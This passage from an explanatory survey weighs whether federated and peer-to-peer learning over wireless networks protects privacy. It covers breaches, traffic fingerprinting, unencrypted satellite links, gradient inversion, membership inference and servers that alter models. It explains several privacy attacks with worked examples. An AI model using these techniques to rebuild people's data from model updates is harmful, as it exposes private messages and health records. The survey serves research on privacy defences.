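404 Media reported that a similar mistake in the settings of Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app, gave a security researcher access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The researcher copied a sample of a million messages to analyse. This was close to the access premise 2 describes, since one database held users' complete chat histories, although the researcher was not a criminal.

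Only one of these accidents clearly arose from work on training models. Microsoft's AI researchers had shared a link to data that others could use to train image-recognition models. In 2023 the cloud security company Wiz discovered that the link also gave access to other files stored beside the training data, 38 terabytes in total, including passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal staff messages, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft stated that the leak exposed no customer data.

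### A mobile operator's core as a central store

Decentralised training over a mobile network still depends on the operator's large central database of subscriber identities. SK Telecom, South Korea's biggest mobile carrier, disclosed in April 2025 that malware had caused a major leak of customer data. The government's investigation ended that July. Insurance Journal (2025) reports the ministry's count of 26.96 million pieces of user data, and Daum's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* describes them as SIM records tied to some 27 million subscriber numbers.

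The intruders had been inside SK Telecom's systems since August 2021. Investigators checked all 42,605 of the company's servers and found 33 types of malware, 27 of them variants of BPFDoor, a program that lets an outsider into a server without logging in. The ministry judged the company negligent and fined it. MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025) lists the main causes as poor password management, a lack of encryption and a failure to deal with earlier incidents.

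The stolen data came to only 9.82 gigabytes, or about 360 bytes per record. The 302.ai files were more than 2,000 times larger, but this theft was arguably more serious because it included the secret keys that SIM cards use to prove their identity to the network. U.S. Forces Korea, the American military command in the country, warned that criminals could use the data to clone SIM cards, take over phone numbers and intercept the codes that banks send by text message. SK Telecom offered affected customers free replacement cards.

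None of this was training data, and decentralised training would not have prevented the theft. A mobile network recognises a phone by checking its response against the operator's own copy of the key, so the operator cannot store the key only on the SIM card. A wireless network that moves all its machine learning onto phones no longer needs a central store of training data, but it still needs this central store of keys.

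## What can someone listening to the wireless link learn?

Premise 3 of the security argument is that eavesdroppers can intercept raw data on its way to a central store. Whether they can read it depends on encryption, which works equally well on raw data and model updates. A fair comparison of centralised and decentralised training therefore uses the same encryption for both. Otherwise, protection that comes from encryption would be counted as a benefit of decentralised training.

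### Two layers of encryption

A phone on a mobile network can encrypt its traffic twice. Radio encryption covers every app but ends at the base station. An app can add end-to-end encryption, usually TLS (Transport Layer Security, which also protects web pages). This second layer ends at the machine that holds the keys for the connection, which may be a front-end computer at a cloud provider.

Neither layer of encryption is guaranteed. 3GPP's *Security requirements and features*, part of the 5G standard, requires phones and base stations to support radio encryption of user data, but makes it "optional to use". The base station switches it on if the core network's policy requires it, and the standard recommends using it whenever regulations permit. The app's developer decides whether to use TLS.

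TLS hides the content of a message but not its destination, because the network needs the address to deliver it. What a listener can see depends on where the listener is:

| Position of the listener | Radio encryption only | TLS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the phone, with an antenna | Size and timing | Addresses, size and timing | Size and timing |
| In the base station, or on unencrypted backhaul | Everything | Addresses, size and timing | Addresses, size and timing |
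| At the app's server | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The table applies equally whether the phone sends the message "see you at the clinic" or a model update computed from it. If both layers of encryption work, an eavesdropper can't read the message or the update, so decentralised training hides no additional content from them. It can help only where encryption is missing, ends before the data reaches its destination, or is broken, perhaps years after someone recorded the traffic.

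### What size and timing reveal

Federated learning traffic has a recognisable pattern even when it is encrypted. The phone receives the shared model in a burst, goes quiet while it trains, and then uploads its update in another burst. An update usually takes about four bytes per parameter, so a model with a million parameters produces uploads of about four megabytes, compared with 21 bytes for the sentence about the clinic.

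On 5G, the base station sends a control record for each transmission, giving the phone's temporary identifier, the direction and the amount of data. Radio encryption never covers these records. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) collected them with a radio receiver on a test network of three devices. From five minutes of records, their program identified which of three types of neural network a device was training: convolutional (common for images), recurrent (for sequences) or transformer. Its F1 score, which counts both wrong labels and missed cases, was 0.930 out of 1. Phones get a new temporary identifier when they reconnect, but in a ten-minute recording, timing alone was enough to match eight identifiers correctly to the three devices.

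The attack is much weaker when traffic may come from outside the three families. When Shuvo and colleagues gave the program such traffic, it rejected only 11.1% and mislabelled the rest. False alarms would be common on a public network, where most traffic has nothing to do with training.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack on encrypted wi-fi that distinguished convolutional from recurrent models with an F1 score above 98%, or up to 91% when some of the models were unfamiliar. The attack assumed a listener at the access point and devices that never change their hardware address, though many phones now change theirs to prevent tracking. According to *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025), such an attacker could also identify the type of data, such as text, audio or video.

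None of these attacks lets an eavesdropper read an update or the user's text. But central training does not send the information they reveal over the wireless link, because the training happens in a data centre. So when encryption works, an eavesdropper learns slightly more from decentralised training than from central training, though the extra information is about the model and not about what the user typed.

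### When encryption ends too early

Some remote mobile masts connect to the core network by satellite. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Look Up*, scanned 39 satellites from one spot in California with consumer equipment and found unencrypted internet traffic on half the links. They estimate that anyone could set up a similar station for about $600. The signals from a single satellite relay may reach up to 40% of the Earth's surface, according to UC San Diego's *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*.

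The team picked up the phone numbers of 2,711 T-Mobile users in nine hours, and the traffic included the contents of calls and text messages. T-Mobile's calls and texts passed through an encryption protocol set to a "null cipher", which leaves the data unencrypted. In a statement published in PC Gamer's *They just really didn't think anyone would look up*, T-Mobile blamed a vendor's misconfiguration at a limited number of remote sites. It has since encrypted call set-up and text messages nationwide. KPU, an Alaskan operator, traced its leak to an encrypted tunnel that unexpectedly ended at the satellite modem instead of continuing across the link.

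Radio encryption did not protect these users, because the leak was beyond the mast. Apps that used TLS kept their content secret even on the unencrypted links. Zhang and colleagues point out that TLS is the default on the internet, whereas organisations often leave their internal links unencrypted. A keyboard app that used TLS would have protected the raw sentence and the model update equally well.

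The team could hear only what the core network sent towards the masts, because the beam in the other direction covers a much smaller area. Without TLS, they could have read the shared model on its way to the phone, but not the sentence or the update, because a phone's uploads travel in the other direction.

### Whole models and changes

What if the eavesdropper can read the uploads? Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, calculated how well such a listener could copy the model on one particular device. In each round, the server picks that device with probability $p$, and the eavesdropper intercepts its upload with probability $\gamma$. If the device's model is $w_t$ and the eavesdropper's estimate is $\hat w_t$, the protection is the expected squared error of the estimate:

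$$\text{protection} = \mathbb{E}\,\|w_t - \hat w_t\|^2$$

Zero protection means that the eavesdropper has a perfect copy. The main results concern the value that the protection approaches after very many rounds.

In federated averaging, devices typically upload their whole model, so a single interception gives the eavesdropper an exact copy. The chance of intercepting nothing in $t$ rounds is $(1-p\gamma)^t$, which approaches zero however small $\gamma$ is. Late in training the model hardly changes, so a copy intercepted then remains nearly correct. This is why Maity and Chakrabarti call such algorithms "0-protected".

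How long an eavesdropper needs to catch an upload from a particular device depends on the size of the federation. Suppose the eavesdropper catches one upload in 100. If the server picks the device in five rounds out of eight, the eavesdropper has a 99.8% chance of catching at least one of its uploads within 1,000 rounds. If the server picks 500 phones per round from a million, the chance for any one phone is about 5% after 10,000 rounds.

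Other algorithms upload only the change, meaning the new parameters minus the ones the server sent. To the server this makes little difference, because it knows the old parameters. An eavesdropper who hears only uploads does not, as an example with one parameter shows:

1. Two phones start at 0.50, and the eavesdropper knows this.
2. The first phone trains to 0.60 and sends +0.10. The second trains to 1.00.
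3. The server averages the two and sends back 0.80.
4. The first phone trains to 0.85 and sends +0.05.

The eavesdropper intercepts both of the first phone's uploads and adds them to get 0.65, but the phone's model is at 0.85. The 0.20 difference is how far the other phone moved the shared model. The protection is the square of this difference, 0.04. If the first phone had sent its whole model, the eavesdropper would have read 0.85 directly.

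For an eavesdropper who intercepts every upload, Maity and Chakrabarti derive a final protection of

$$p(1-p)\sum_k \|r_k\|^2 \;+\; \Bigl\|(w_0-\hat w_0) + p\sum_k r_k\Bigr\|^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the eavesdropper's error in guessing how far the shared model had moved from the device's own version by round $k$. The eavesdropper has all the uploads, so they drop out of the formula, leaving only uncertainty about the starting point and the other devices' influence.

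They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Eight devices, each with 6,250 images, trained a small image-recognition network for 30 rounds. The eavesdropper intercepted half of one device's uploads. For each upload it missed, it used half of the last change it had intercepted or estimated. The device's own model reached an accuracy of 55% to 63%. The eavesdropper's copy reached 20% to 30% if it started from the device's true model, but only about 10%, no better than guessing, if it started from zeros. When all eight devices took part in every round, the copy ended at about 12%, and intercepting every upload raised this only to about 13%.

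This protection disappears if the eavesdropper also hears the download. The device's new model is the shared model it received plus the change it sent, so anyone who intercepts both in the same round can add them to get an exact copy of the new model. Maity and Chakrabarti assume that the eavesdropper monitors only the uplink. That is a strong assumption for a radio network, where the download is also sent by radio. The satellite listener in California heard only the downlink.

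The result also shows protection mainly for the model, and only indirectly for personal data. Attackers try to rebuild training records from captured changes, and they don't need a perfect copy of the model to try. In a second experiment, Maity and Chakrabarti rebuilt training images from changes, and also from whole models to which the device had added noise for differential privacy. The images from the changes were poor but had clearer outlines than those from the noisy models.

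Even so, they count the changes as better protected, because they judge protection by how well the eavesdropper's copy of the model classifies the rebuilt images. The copy got under 1% right when devices sent changes, against 13% to 38% when they sent noisy whole models. This score is a poor measure of privacy, because a bad copy of the model fails on any image, and a person can recognise a face in a rebuilt photograph without the model. The noise was also very light (ε was 100), because stricter settings badly reduced the model's accuracy.

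### More rounds, more chances

Decentralised training sends updates over the air repeatedly, whereas central training needs to send each record only once. For large deployments, the estimates of phones and rounds in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* imply between 25,000 and 50 million uploads per training run. When peers exchange updates directly, the number of messages also depends on the number of links. A hundred phones in a ring send 200 messages per round, but they would send 9,900 if each phone had a link to every other. One radio broadcast can reach several neighbours at once, but a message to a distant neighbour may cross the air more than once.

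Suppose an eavesdropper has an independent 1% chance of catching any message, and none of them is encrypted. A sentence that the phone uploads once has a 1% chance of exposure. If the phone instead trains on the sentence in 100 rounds, the eavesdropper will catch at least one of its updates with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

In a ring, the phone sends each update to two neighbours, and the figure rises to 87%.

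These percentages are not directly comparable, because a captured upload of raw data contains the whole sentence, while a captured update may reveal none of it. If decentralised training sends 100 updates to a server, it is as risky for this sentence as central training when the eavesdropper can rebuild the sentence from about one captured update in 100. Decentralised training is safer below that rate and riskier above it.

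Real interceptions are not independent. Someone parked outside the clinic with a good antenna may catch every message for an hour and none after driving away, so extra messages during that hour add little to the chance of catching at least one. A phone in a federation of millions may take part in only a few rounds, so 100 rounds is more realistic for a small group of hospitals or sensors.

If devices send only changes to the model, an eavesdropper has to listen in every round to track it, as *ModShift* (2025) notes. But a single clearly intercepted update may be enough to expose the user's data.

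### Signals that add up in the air

Some proposed wireless systems cannot simply encrypt each update. In over-the-air aggregation, all devices transmit at the same time on the same frequencies, and their radio waves add up on the way to the receiver. Each device uses a separate waveform for each number in its gradient and sets the waveform's strength to match that number. If one device sends 3 and another sends 5, the antenna receives roughly 8. The server gets the sum without receiving each device's signal separately, so 100 devices need no more spectrum than 10.

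Ordinary encryption would ruin the sum, because adding an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 5 would not give an encrypted 8. The devices therefore send the numbers as unencrypted signal strengths, which anyone with a suitable receiver can measure.

Zhu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air*, argue that the adding-up is itself a protection. With $N$ devices, the server receives

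$$g = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n g_n + \xi\Bigr)$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of device $n$, $c_n$ is the fading (how much its signal gains or loses on the way) and $\xi$ is noise in the receiver. They measure leakage as mutual information, the amount by which seeing $g$ reduces uncertainty about one device's $g_n$. They prove that it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ or faster. If all devices have similar data and there is no noise, the limit for one round is

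$$I \le \frac{C d}{N-1} + \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the gradient that vary independently and $C$ is a constant that depends on the gradients. Noise lowers the limit further. In simulations with a network that learned to recognise handwritten letters, the estimated leakage also fell as more devices joined.

The limit falls as more devices join but rises with the model's size. With 100 devices and a million independent entries, the second term alone allows about 7,250 bits to leak per round, and the sentence about the clinic takes only 168. The true leakage may be far lower, because the formula gives only an upper limit, but a limit this high does not rule out the receiver learning the sentence.

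The proof also assumes that the devices' datasets are independent of each other and that fading varies independently between devices and between rounds. It covers one round at a time, so leakage can build up over a training run. It limits only the average leakage, which may not protect a user with an unusual message. Zhu and colleagues defend using the average on the grounds that worst cases are relatively unlikely.

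The most important condition is where the listener is. In the proof, the listener is the server, a curious participant. Devices adjust their power to make up for their distance from the server, so that no device drowns out the others there, but they don't adjust for an eavesdropper elsewhere. Suppose 100 phones transmit with equal power, and an eavesdropper is 10 metres from one of them and 100 metres from each of the others. In open space, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so the near phone's signal arrives 100 times as strong as any other and supplies half of the received power. As a result, the second term of the limit is about 70 times higher for that phone than it would be at the server. Zhu and colleagues write that eavesdroppers can access only the combined updates, but near a phone, the combination consists largely of that phone's update.

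### Protection in the signal itself

Physical-layer security is meant to keep the eavesdropper's reception worse than the intended receiver's, without relying on a cipher. In one common method, transmitters add artificial noise shaped to cancel out at the intended receiver but not elsewhere. *Secure Over-the-Air Computation Against Multiple Eavesdroppers using Correlated Artificial Noise* (2025) applies this method to over-the-air aggregation, where it could provide protection that ordinary encryption does not.

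In *MaxModShift* (2026), devices alter the model updates they transmit so that an eavesdropper ends up with the wrong model. They tell the server about the alteration over a separate secure channel. But each device transmits its updates on its own channel, so the signals do not add together in the air and ordinary encryption would also work. The devices could encrypt all their updates with a short key sent over the secure channel.

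Decoy signals are another option. *Optimizing Model Splitting and Device Task Assignment* (2025) considers devices that each train one part of a model and pass their results along a chain, while other devices transmit deceptive signals. The analysis assumes that an eavesdropper keeps only the strongest signal. An eavesdropper with several antennas who records all the signals and separates them later would not fit that assumption. The people being recorded have no way to check which kind of eavesdropper they face.

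## How much personal data can be rebuilt from a model update?

Premise 5 of the security argument seems plausible because a model update is a long list of numbers that looks nothing like a text message or a photograph. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) states the premise without qualification, saying that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users". It also lists leakage from gradients among the threats to federated learning.

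Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training records from a model update. The attacker needs a readable update and the parameters from which the device started training. An aggregation server has both, and so does an eavesdropper who can read the traffic in both directions.

### A record recovered by division

A neural network passes its input through layers of small units called neurons. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each number in the record $x$ by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias, so $z = Wx + b$. If $\delta$ (the error) is the rate at which the loss rises with $z$, the gradients are

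$$\nabla_W \ell = \delta x \qquad\qquad \nabla_b \ell = \delta$$

Suppose a record consists of two numbers, $x = (3, 5)$, and the error is 0.2. The gradient for the weights is (0.6, 1.0) and the gradient for the bias is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (3, 5), the exact record.

Averaging can prevent this. A second record, (1, 2), has an error of −0.1, which gives gradients of (−0.1, −0.2) and −0.1. If the phone trains on both records together, it sends the averages, (0.25, 0.4) and 0.05. The division now gives (5, 8), which is twice the first record minus the second and matches neither.

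But in many networks a neuron outputs zero whenever $z$ is negative, and a record that makes $z$ negative adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch makes a neuron's $z$ positive, the division returns that record exactly, however large the batch is.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that uses each record recovered this way to uncover others. Suppose another neuron has already revealed (3, 5). The attacker runs that record through a copy of the model, calculates its share of the averaged gradients, (0.3, 0.5) and 0.1, and subtracts it. This leaves (−0.05, −0.1) and −0.05. Dividing (−0.05, −0.1) by −0.05 gives (1, 2), the second record. Calculating a record's share requires its label, the answer the model should have given. The attacker tries every label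 and keeps the one that reproduces the observed gradient. If none does, the candidate is a mixture of records, and the attacker discards it.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The server, a curious participant, recovered these shares of the records:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
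| HARUS (phone sensor data on people's movements) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The attack recovered unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records activate. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 in five passes and then stalled, and the earliest were visibly darker and less typical than the rest. Someone whose data differs from everyone else's therefore faces a higher-than-average risk.

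The attack works only if every neuron in the first layer receives the whole input. Many image models instead start with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the picture. The tests also used random starting weights and a single gradient step, whereas federated averaging usually takes many steps.

### Guessing the data and matching the gradient

When division does not work, an attacker can search for data that would have produced the same gradient. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, describe the search, which runs as follows for an image:

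1. Work out the label from the gradient.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient that the model would produce for this image and label.
4. Measure the mismatch with the gradient that the device sent.
5. Adjust the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, and go back to step 3.

In the one-neuron example, a guess of (1, 1) with the error held at 0.2 gives a weight gradient of (0.2, 0.2), while the observed one is (0.6, 1.0). The first entry is too low by 0.4 and the second by 0.8, so the attacker raises both numbers in the guess, the second twice as fast. For a real image, Guo and colleagues repeated the loop 24,000 times. The search looks for

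$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; D\bigl(\nabla \ell(w; x, y),\, g\bigr) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $g$ is the observed gradient, $y$ is the label, $D$ measures the mismatch, and $R$ is a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Its public code attacked relatively simple networks, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients, added a penalty for noisy images, and rebuilt higher-resolution pictures from ResNet, a deeper type of network. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports that both attacks work less well on batches of more than eight images, though a later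 attack handled 48. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them.

### Images under more realistic conditions

A phone that takes several training steps before sending its update sends only their combined effect. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this hinders rebuilding images. They scored the rebuilt images by how different they looked from the originals, with 0 meaning identical and anything above 0.1 counting as unrecognisable. For batches of four small colour images, the score was 0.02 after one step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. A phone with thousands of examples would take many more than eight steps.

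Two studies differ on how much it helps an attacker to know the device's training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. Du and colleagues found that it barely mattered, with a score after ten small batches of 0.143 with the settings and 0.145 without. Guo and colleagues found a large difference when devices went through their data five times in batches of 16. A server that imitated this training rebuilt images with a similarity of 0.53 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match, while a server that treated the update as a single gradient reached only 0.13. Guo and colleagues still considered the better result unsatisfactory for an attacker.

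The server would normally know these settings, because it sends the phones their training program in the typical round that Avent and colleagues describe. Both groups, however, suggest that it may not know them.

Larger amounts of data also make the search harder. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well only for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch produces the same gradient. A batch of 64 colour images at 128 × 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, so the gradient from a model with a million parameters could not identify it uniquely. The 21-character sentence about the clinic is too short for this result to protect it.

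Even a recognisable rebuilt image may lack the private detail. In Du and colleagues' tests, the attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and lost numbers and text. Guo and colleagues report that records with the same label are also harder to separate because their gradients are similar. Gradients also become more alike as training progresses. With one common image model, Du and colleagues could no longer rebuild recognisable pictures after about 15 of 100 rounds. Users who took part earlier are still at risk, since a curious server can choose which rounds to attack.

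Valadi and colleagues mostly failed to rebuild images from model updates, even under conditions that made the attack easier. They attacked five modern image models at their usual resolution, with one image per update, one training step and a known label. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and with a second image in the update the result was almost entirely noise. Three models that locate objects in pictures also resisted the attack when trained in the normal way.

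A failed attack may mean only that the search was poor, so Valadi and colleagues looked for another explanation. They blended the true image with random noise in varying proportions. From each blend, they compared a small step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. For the three object-locating models, at least one random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true image did in 88% to 97% of comparisons. An attacker starting from noise would therefore have had almost nothing to guide the search towards the true image.

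This is strong evidence that the usual search fails on those models, but it covers a narrow set of attacks. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have an image generator trained on similar pictures. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about relying on extra training steps to protect data. It studies devices that adapt a large image model by training a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. Each device had 16 images and took two to eight training steps. The images were harder to rebuild than after a single step, but one attack that used an image generator improved as the number of steps grew.

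Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project did not continue beyond the pilot. Valadi and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm that uncertainty about gradient inversion can cause. However, their own experiments used images, whereas the Swedish model used tables of patient data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered complete batches of 64 records from tabular data, though under conditions that favour the attacker.

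### Text

A language model usually begins with a table that holds one row of numbers for each word or word fragment. When a phone trains on "see you at the clinic", only the rows for those words receive a gradient. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can therefore identify the words from which rows changed. The rows do not reveal the order of the words, but the part of the model that encodes word positions can if the update comes from a single sentence. Developers can prevent both leaks by keeping these parts of the model fixed during training.

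Feng and colleagues' own attack works without those rows. It alternates between searching for the words and searching for their order. Many models randomly disable some neurons during training, which disturbs the gradient, so the word search also estimates which neurons were off. The attack recovered up to 92.9% of the training text under the standard test conditions. When the word table was fixed and neurons were randomly off, its recovery rate was up to 48.5 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack. It also remained effective in tests with batches of up to 128.

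These experiments used models that classify text, but a keyboard predicts the next word. Feng and colleagues expect next-word models to be easier to attack, because the model's own predictions help the attacker put the words in order. Du and colleagues expect text generation to raise new difficulties, because its gradients accumulate word by word. They also point out that large language models train on enormous batches, though a phone's share of the data is much smaller.

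*SOMP* (2026) reconstructs text from gradients averaged over several samples, and improves most on earlier attacks when the texts are long and the batches large. Guo and colleagues could rebuild only low-resolution images from LoRA gradients, but *MineGrad* (2026) reconstructs text from them. It scores at or near the maximum of 1 on two standard measures of overlap with the original, but does worse on longer texts. Sending fewer numbers, as LoRA does, therefore does not reliably protect short texts.

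Recovery rates can overstate or understate the harm to a user. Du and colleagues note that one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence, so a close match can be less revealing than it looks. But an attacker who recovers only "clinic" from a five-word sentence may have the word the user most wanted to keep private.

### A server that alters the model

A server can increase the leakage if it becomes an active attacker and changes the model it sends out. A device with $B$ records in its batch returns the average of their gradients:

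$$g = \frac{1}{B}\Bigl(g_t + \sum_{k \neq t} g_k\Bigr)$$

If the server chooses parameters for which every record except the target $t$ has a gradient close to zero, the device returns little more than the target's gradient divided by the batch size $B$, so a larger batch no longer hides the record. The server can instead insert a layer that sorts the records by a property such as brightness, then separate their gradients and recover each record by division.

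Guo and colleagues tested the sorting method and recovered at least 60 images exactly, even from batches of 64. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi changed the biases in the first layer so that each neuron responded to a suitable number of records. The server then recovered 98% of the photographs in a batch of 300, compared with 11.9% when it left the model unchanged. Guo and colleagues also report that attacks which isolate one record remain effective when devices take several training steps, so extra local training does not necessarily protect the data either.

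Such attacks are practical only if they go unnoticed. Guo et al. and Du et al. both consider them easy to detect because the altered models look abnormal. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check that a device can run on a model before training, and concludes that with such checks these attacks do not seriously threaten practical systems. But someone has to install the check, and phone owners are unlikely to inspect a model's parameters themselves. With Gboard, Google supplies both the server and the app. A check inside the app could catch an intruder who had taken over the server, but users would still have to trust Google to include it and keep it working.

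### Finding out whether a record was used

An attacker may learn personal information without reconstructing any data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with heart failure, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Pasquini and colleagues use a simple test in which the attacker gives the model a record and calculates a score that is low when the model is confident and correct. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was used in training.

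To measure success, they run the test on $m$ records that were in the training data, $x_i$, and $m$ that were not, $o_i$. If $A$ is 1 when the attacker guesses "used" and 0 otherwise, the result is

$$M = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[A(x_i) + 1 - A(o_i)\bigr] - \frac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting one half makes $M$ zero for random guessing. Suppose an attacker tests 100 records that were used and 100 that were not, and guesses "used" for 70 of the first group and 40 of the second. The attacker is right about 70 used records and 60 unused ones. That is 130 out of 200, or 65%, so $M$ is 0.15.

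An average like this can hide serious harm to a few people. If the attacker correctly identifies ten of the 100 used records and guesses "not used" for the other 190, 110 of the 200 guesses are correct and $M$ is only 0.05, even though the attacker is right about all ten people it identified. The average can also make an attack look more useful than it is. If only one in 1,000 candidate records was used, the first attacker would raise about 400 false alarms for every 1,000 candidates.

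The attacker can run the test on a finished model, so central training does not prevent it. Decentralised training also lets a curious participant test updates from individual devices during training. Valadi and colleagues note that even when nobody can rebuild an image, gradients may still reveal attributes of the data or patterns across rounds.

### When an update is nearly as revealing as the data

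| Condition | Nearly as revealing as the data | Much less revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Records behind the update | One record or a small batch | Hundreds of records, many with the same label |
| Local training | One gradient step | Many steps |
| Type of data | Short text, small images, unusual records | Large, typical photographs |
| Model | First layer that receives the whole input, or a trainable word table | Modern image model in its usual form, after the early rounds |
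| Attacker | Can alter the model | Can only read updates |

The conditions interact, so we can't judge how well a language model would protect two messages in a batch from how well a modern image model protects two photographs. A keyboard has conditions from both columns. Its data is short text and the server normally knows the training settings, but each phone takes many steps on many sentences. None of these studies reproduces that combination closely enough to estimate how often an attacker would recover the sentence about the clinic.

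Failed attacks also don't set a limit on what an attacker can learn. In 2025, researchers proved that attacks which recover only isolated records can obtain just part of a typical large batch. The proof was correct, but a year later Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi exceeded this limit by subtracting each recovered record and then looking for newly isolated ones.

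## Does removing the aggregation server improve privacy?

A curious neighbour in peer-to-peer learning can try gradient inversion and membership inference on the updates, just as a curious server can, even though supporters often say that peer-to-peer learning is more private because it has no such server.

Researchers disagree about the overall effect. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that removing the server gives users less privacy, or at best the same. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, and Ji, Maag and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, argue that it generally gives them more. These two teams share two members. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compare, because a curious neighbour in a decentralised system learns more than another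 user of a federated system would, but usually less than the server would.

### What a curious neighbour learns

Pasquini and colleagues give two reasons why neighbours' individual updates reveal more than the combined model that a federated user receives.

One privacy risk of removing the server is that each phone's model leans towards its own data and that of nearby phones, which Pasquini and colleagues call local generalisation. Membership inference works better on a model that fits someone's data unusually well. In the researchers' example of a five-user chain, the first user averages two models per round and the next three users average three each. The fifth user's update therefore has a weight of only 1/54 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) when it reaches the first user, while the second user's has a weight of 1/2. In a federation of five users with equal amounts of data, every update would have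 a weight of 1/5. When the researchers tested the first user's model on everyone's data, the loss was higher for users further along the chain.

The other reason is "system knowledge". A user with several neighbours can compare their updates to isolate one neighbour's contribution. The attacker averages the other neighbours' updates to estimate the influence of the rest of the network, then subtracts this estimate from the victim's update. If the estimate is good, what remains depends mainly on the victim's own data.

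Adding links to the network reduces local generalisation because updates spread faster, but it increases system knowledge because each user sees more updates. Pasquini and colleagues argue that no topology avoids both problems.

To measure the effect, they compared D-PSGD, the standard peer-to-peer algorithm, with federated averaging. Users had equal random shares of an image collection (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL10) and trained an image-recognition network called ResNet20. The main tests used three kinds of topology:

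- a torus, which is a grid with its opposite edges joined, so that each of 36 users has four neighbours;
- random networks of 36 users with 3, 6, 12 or 24 neighbours each;
- a real social network with 32 members and an average of 5.74 links each.

In the federated version, every user took part in every round and trained on one batch, so federated and decentralised training would be equivalent if every peer were linked to every other. Because the two methods learn at different speeds, Pasquini and colleagues compared them when their models were equally overfitted, with the same gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones.

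Pasquini and colleagues found that, before the federated model began to overfit, a curious user's membership inference did little better than guessing. In peer-to-peer learning, the same attack already worked on neighbours' updates at that stage. The attack's success rates in the two settings converged only at the end of training, when all the peers had nearly the same model. Pasquini and colleagues plot the gap over the course of training but give no single figure for it.

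Updates revealed less about users' data in random networks with more links, and more in a torus of 64 users, where they had further to travel. Training for two or three steps between exchanges made membership inference easier, although extra steps usually make it harder to rebuild images from updates. Tests on film reviews gave similar results.

### How a neighbour can gain the server's powers

A federated server already has the starting parameters that gradient inversion requires. A neighbour receives only the victim's new parameters, but can calculate the old ones, and from them the gradient, if it also has links to all the victim's other neighbours:

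$$w_v^t = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} w_u^{t-1/2} \qquad\qquad \nabla \ell = \frac{w_v^t - w_v^{t+1/2}}{\eta}$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set containing the victim $v$ and all its neighbours. Suppose the victim, the attacker and a third phone sent values of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.90 for one parameter in the last round. The victim averaged them to get 0.60. If the victim now sends 0.57 and the learning rate is 0.1, the gradient for this parameter is (0.60 − 0.57) / 0.1 = 0.3. Pasquini and colleagues rebuilt images this way from batches of 16, with the same quality a server would have achieved.

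The attacker can try different subsets of its neighbours and keep the one whose average model best explains the victim's update, so it doesn't need to know how the network is connected. In the first round, it doesn't need the extra links, because all the phones normally start from the same parameters. Near the end of training, the phones' models are almost identical, so the attacker can again use its own model as the victim's starting point.

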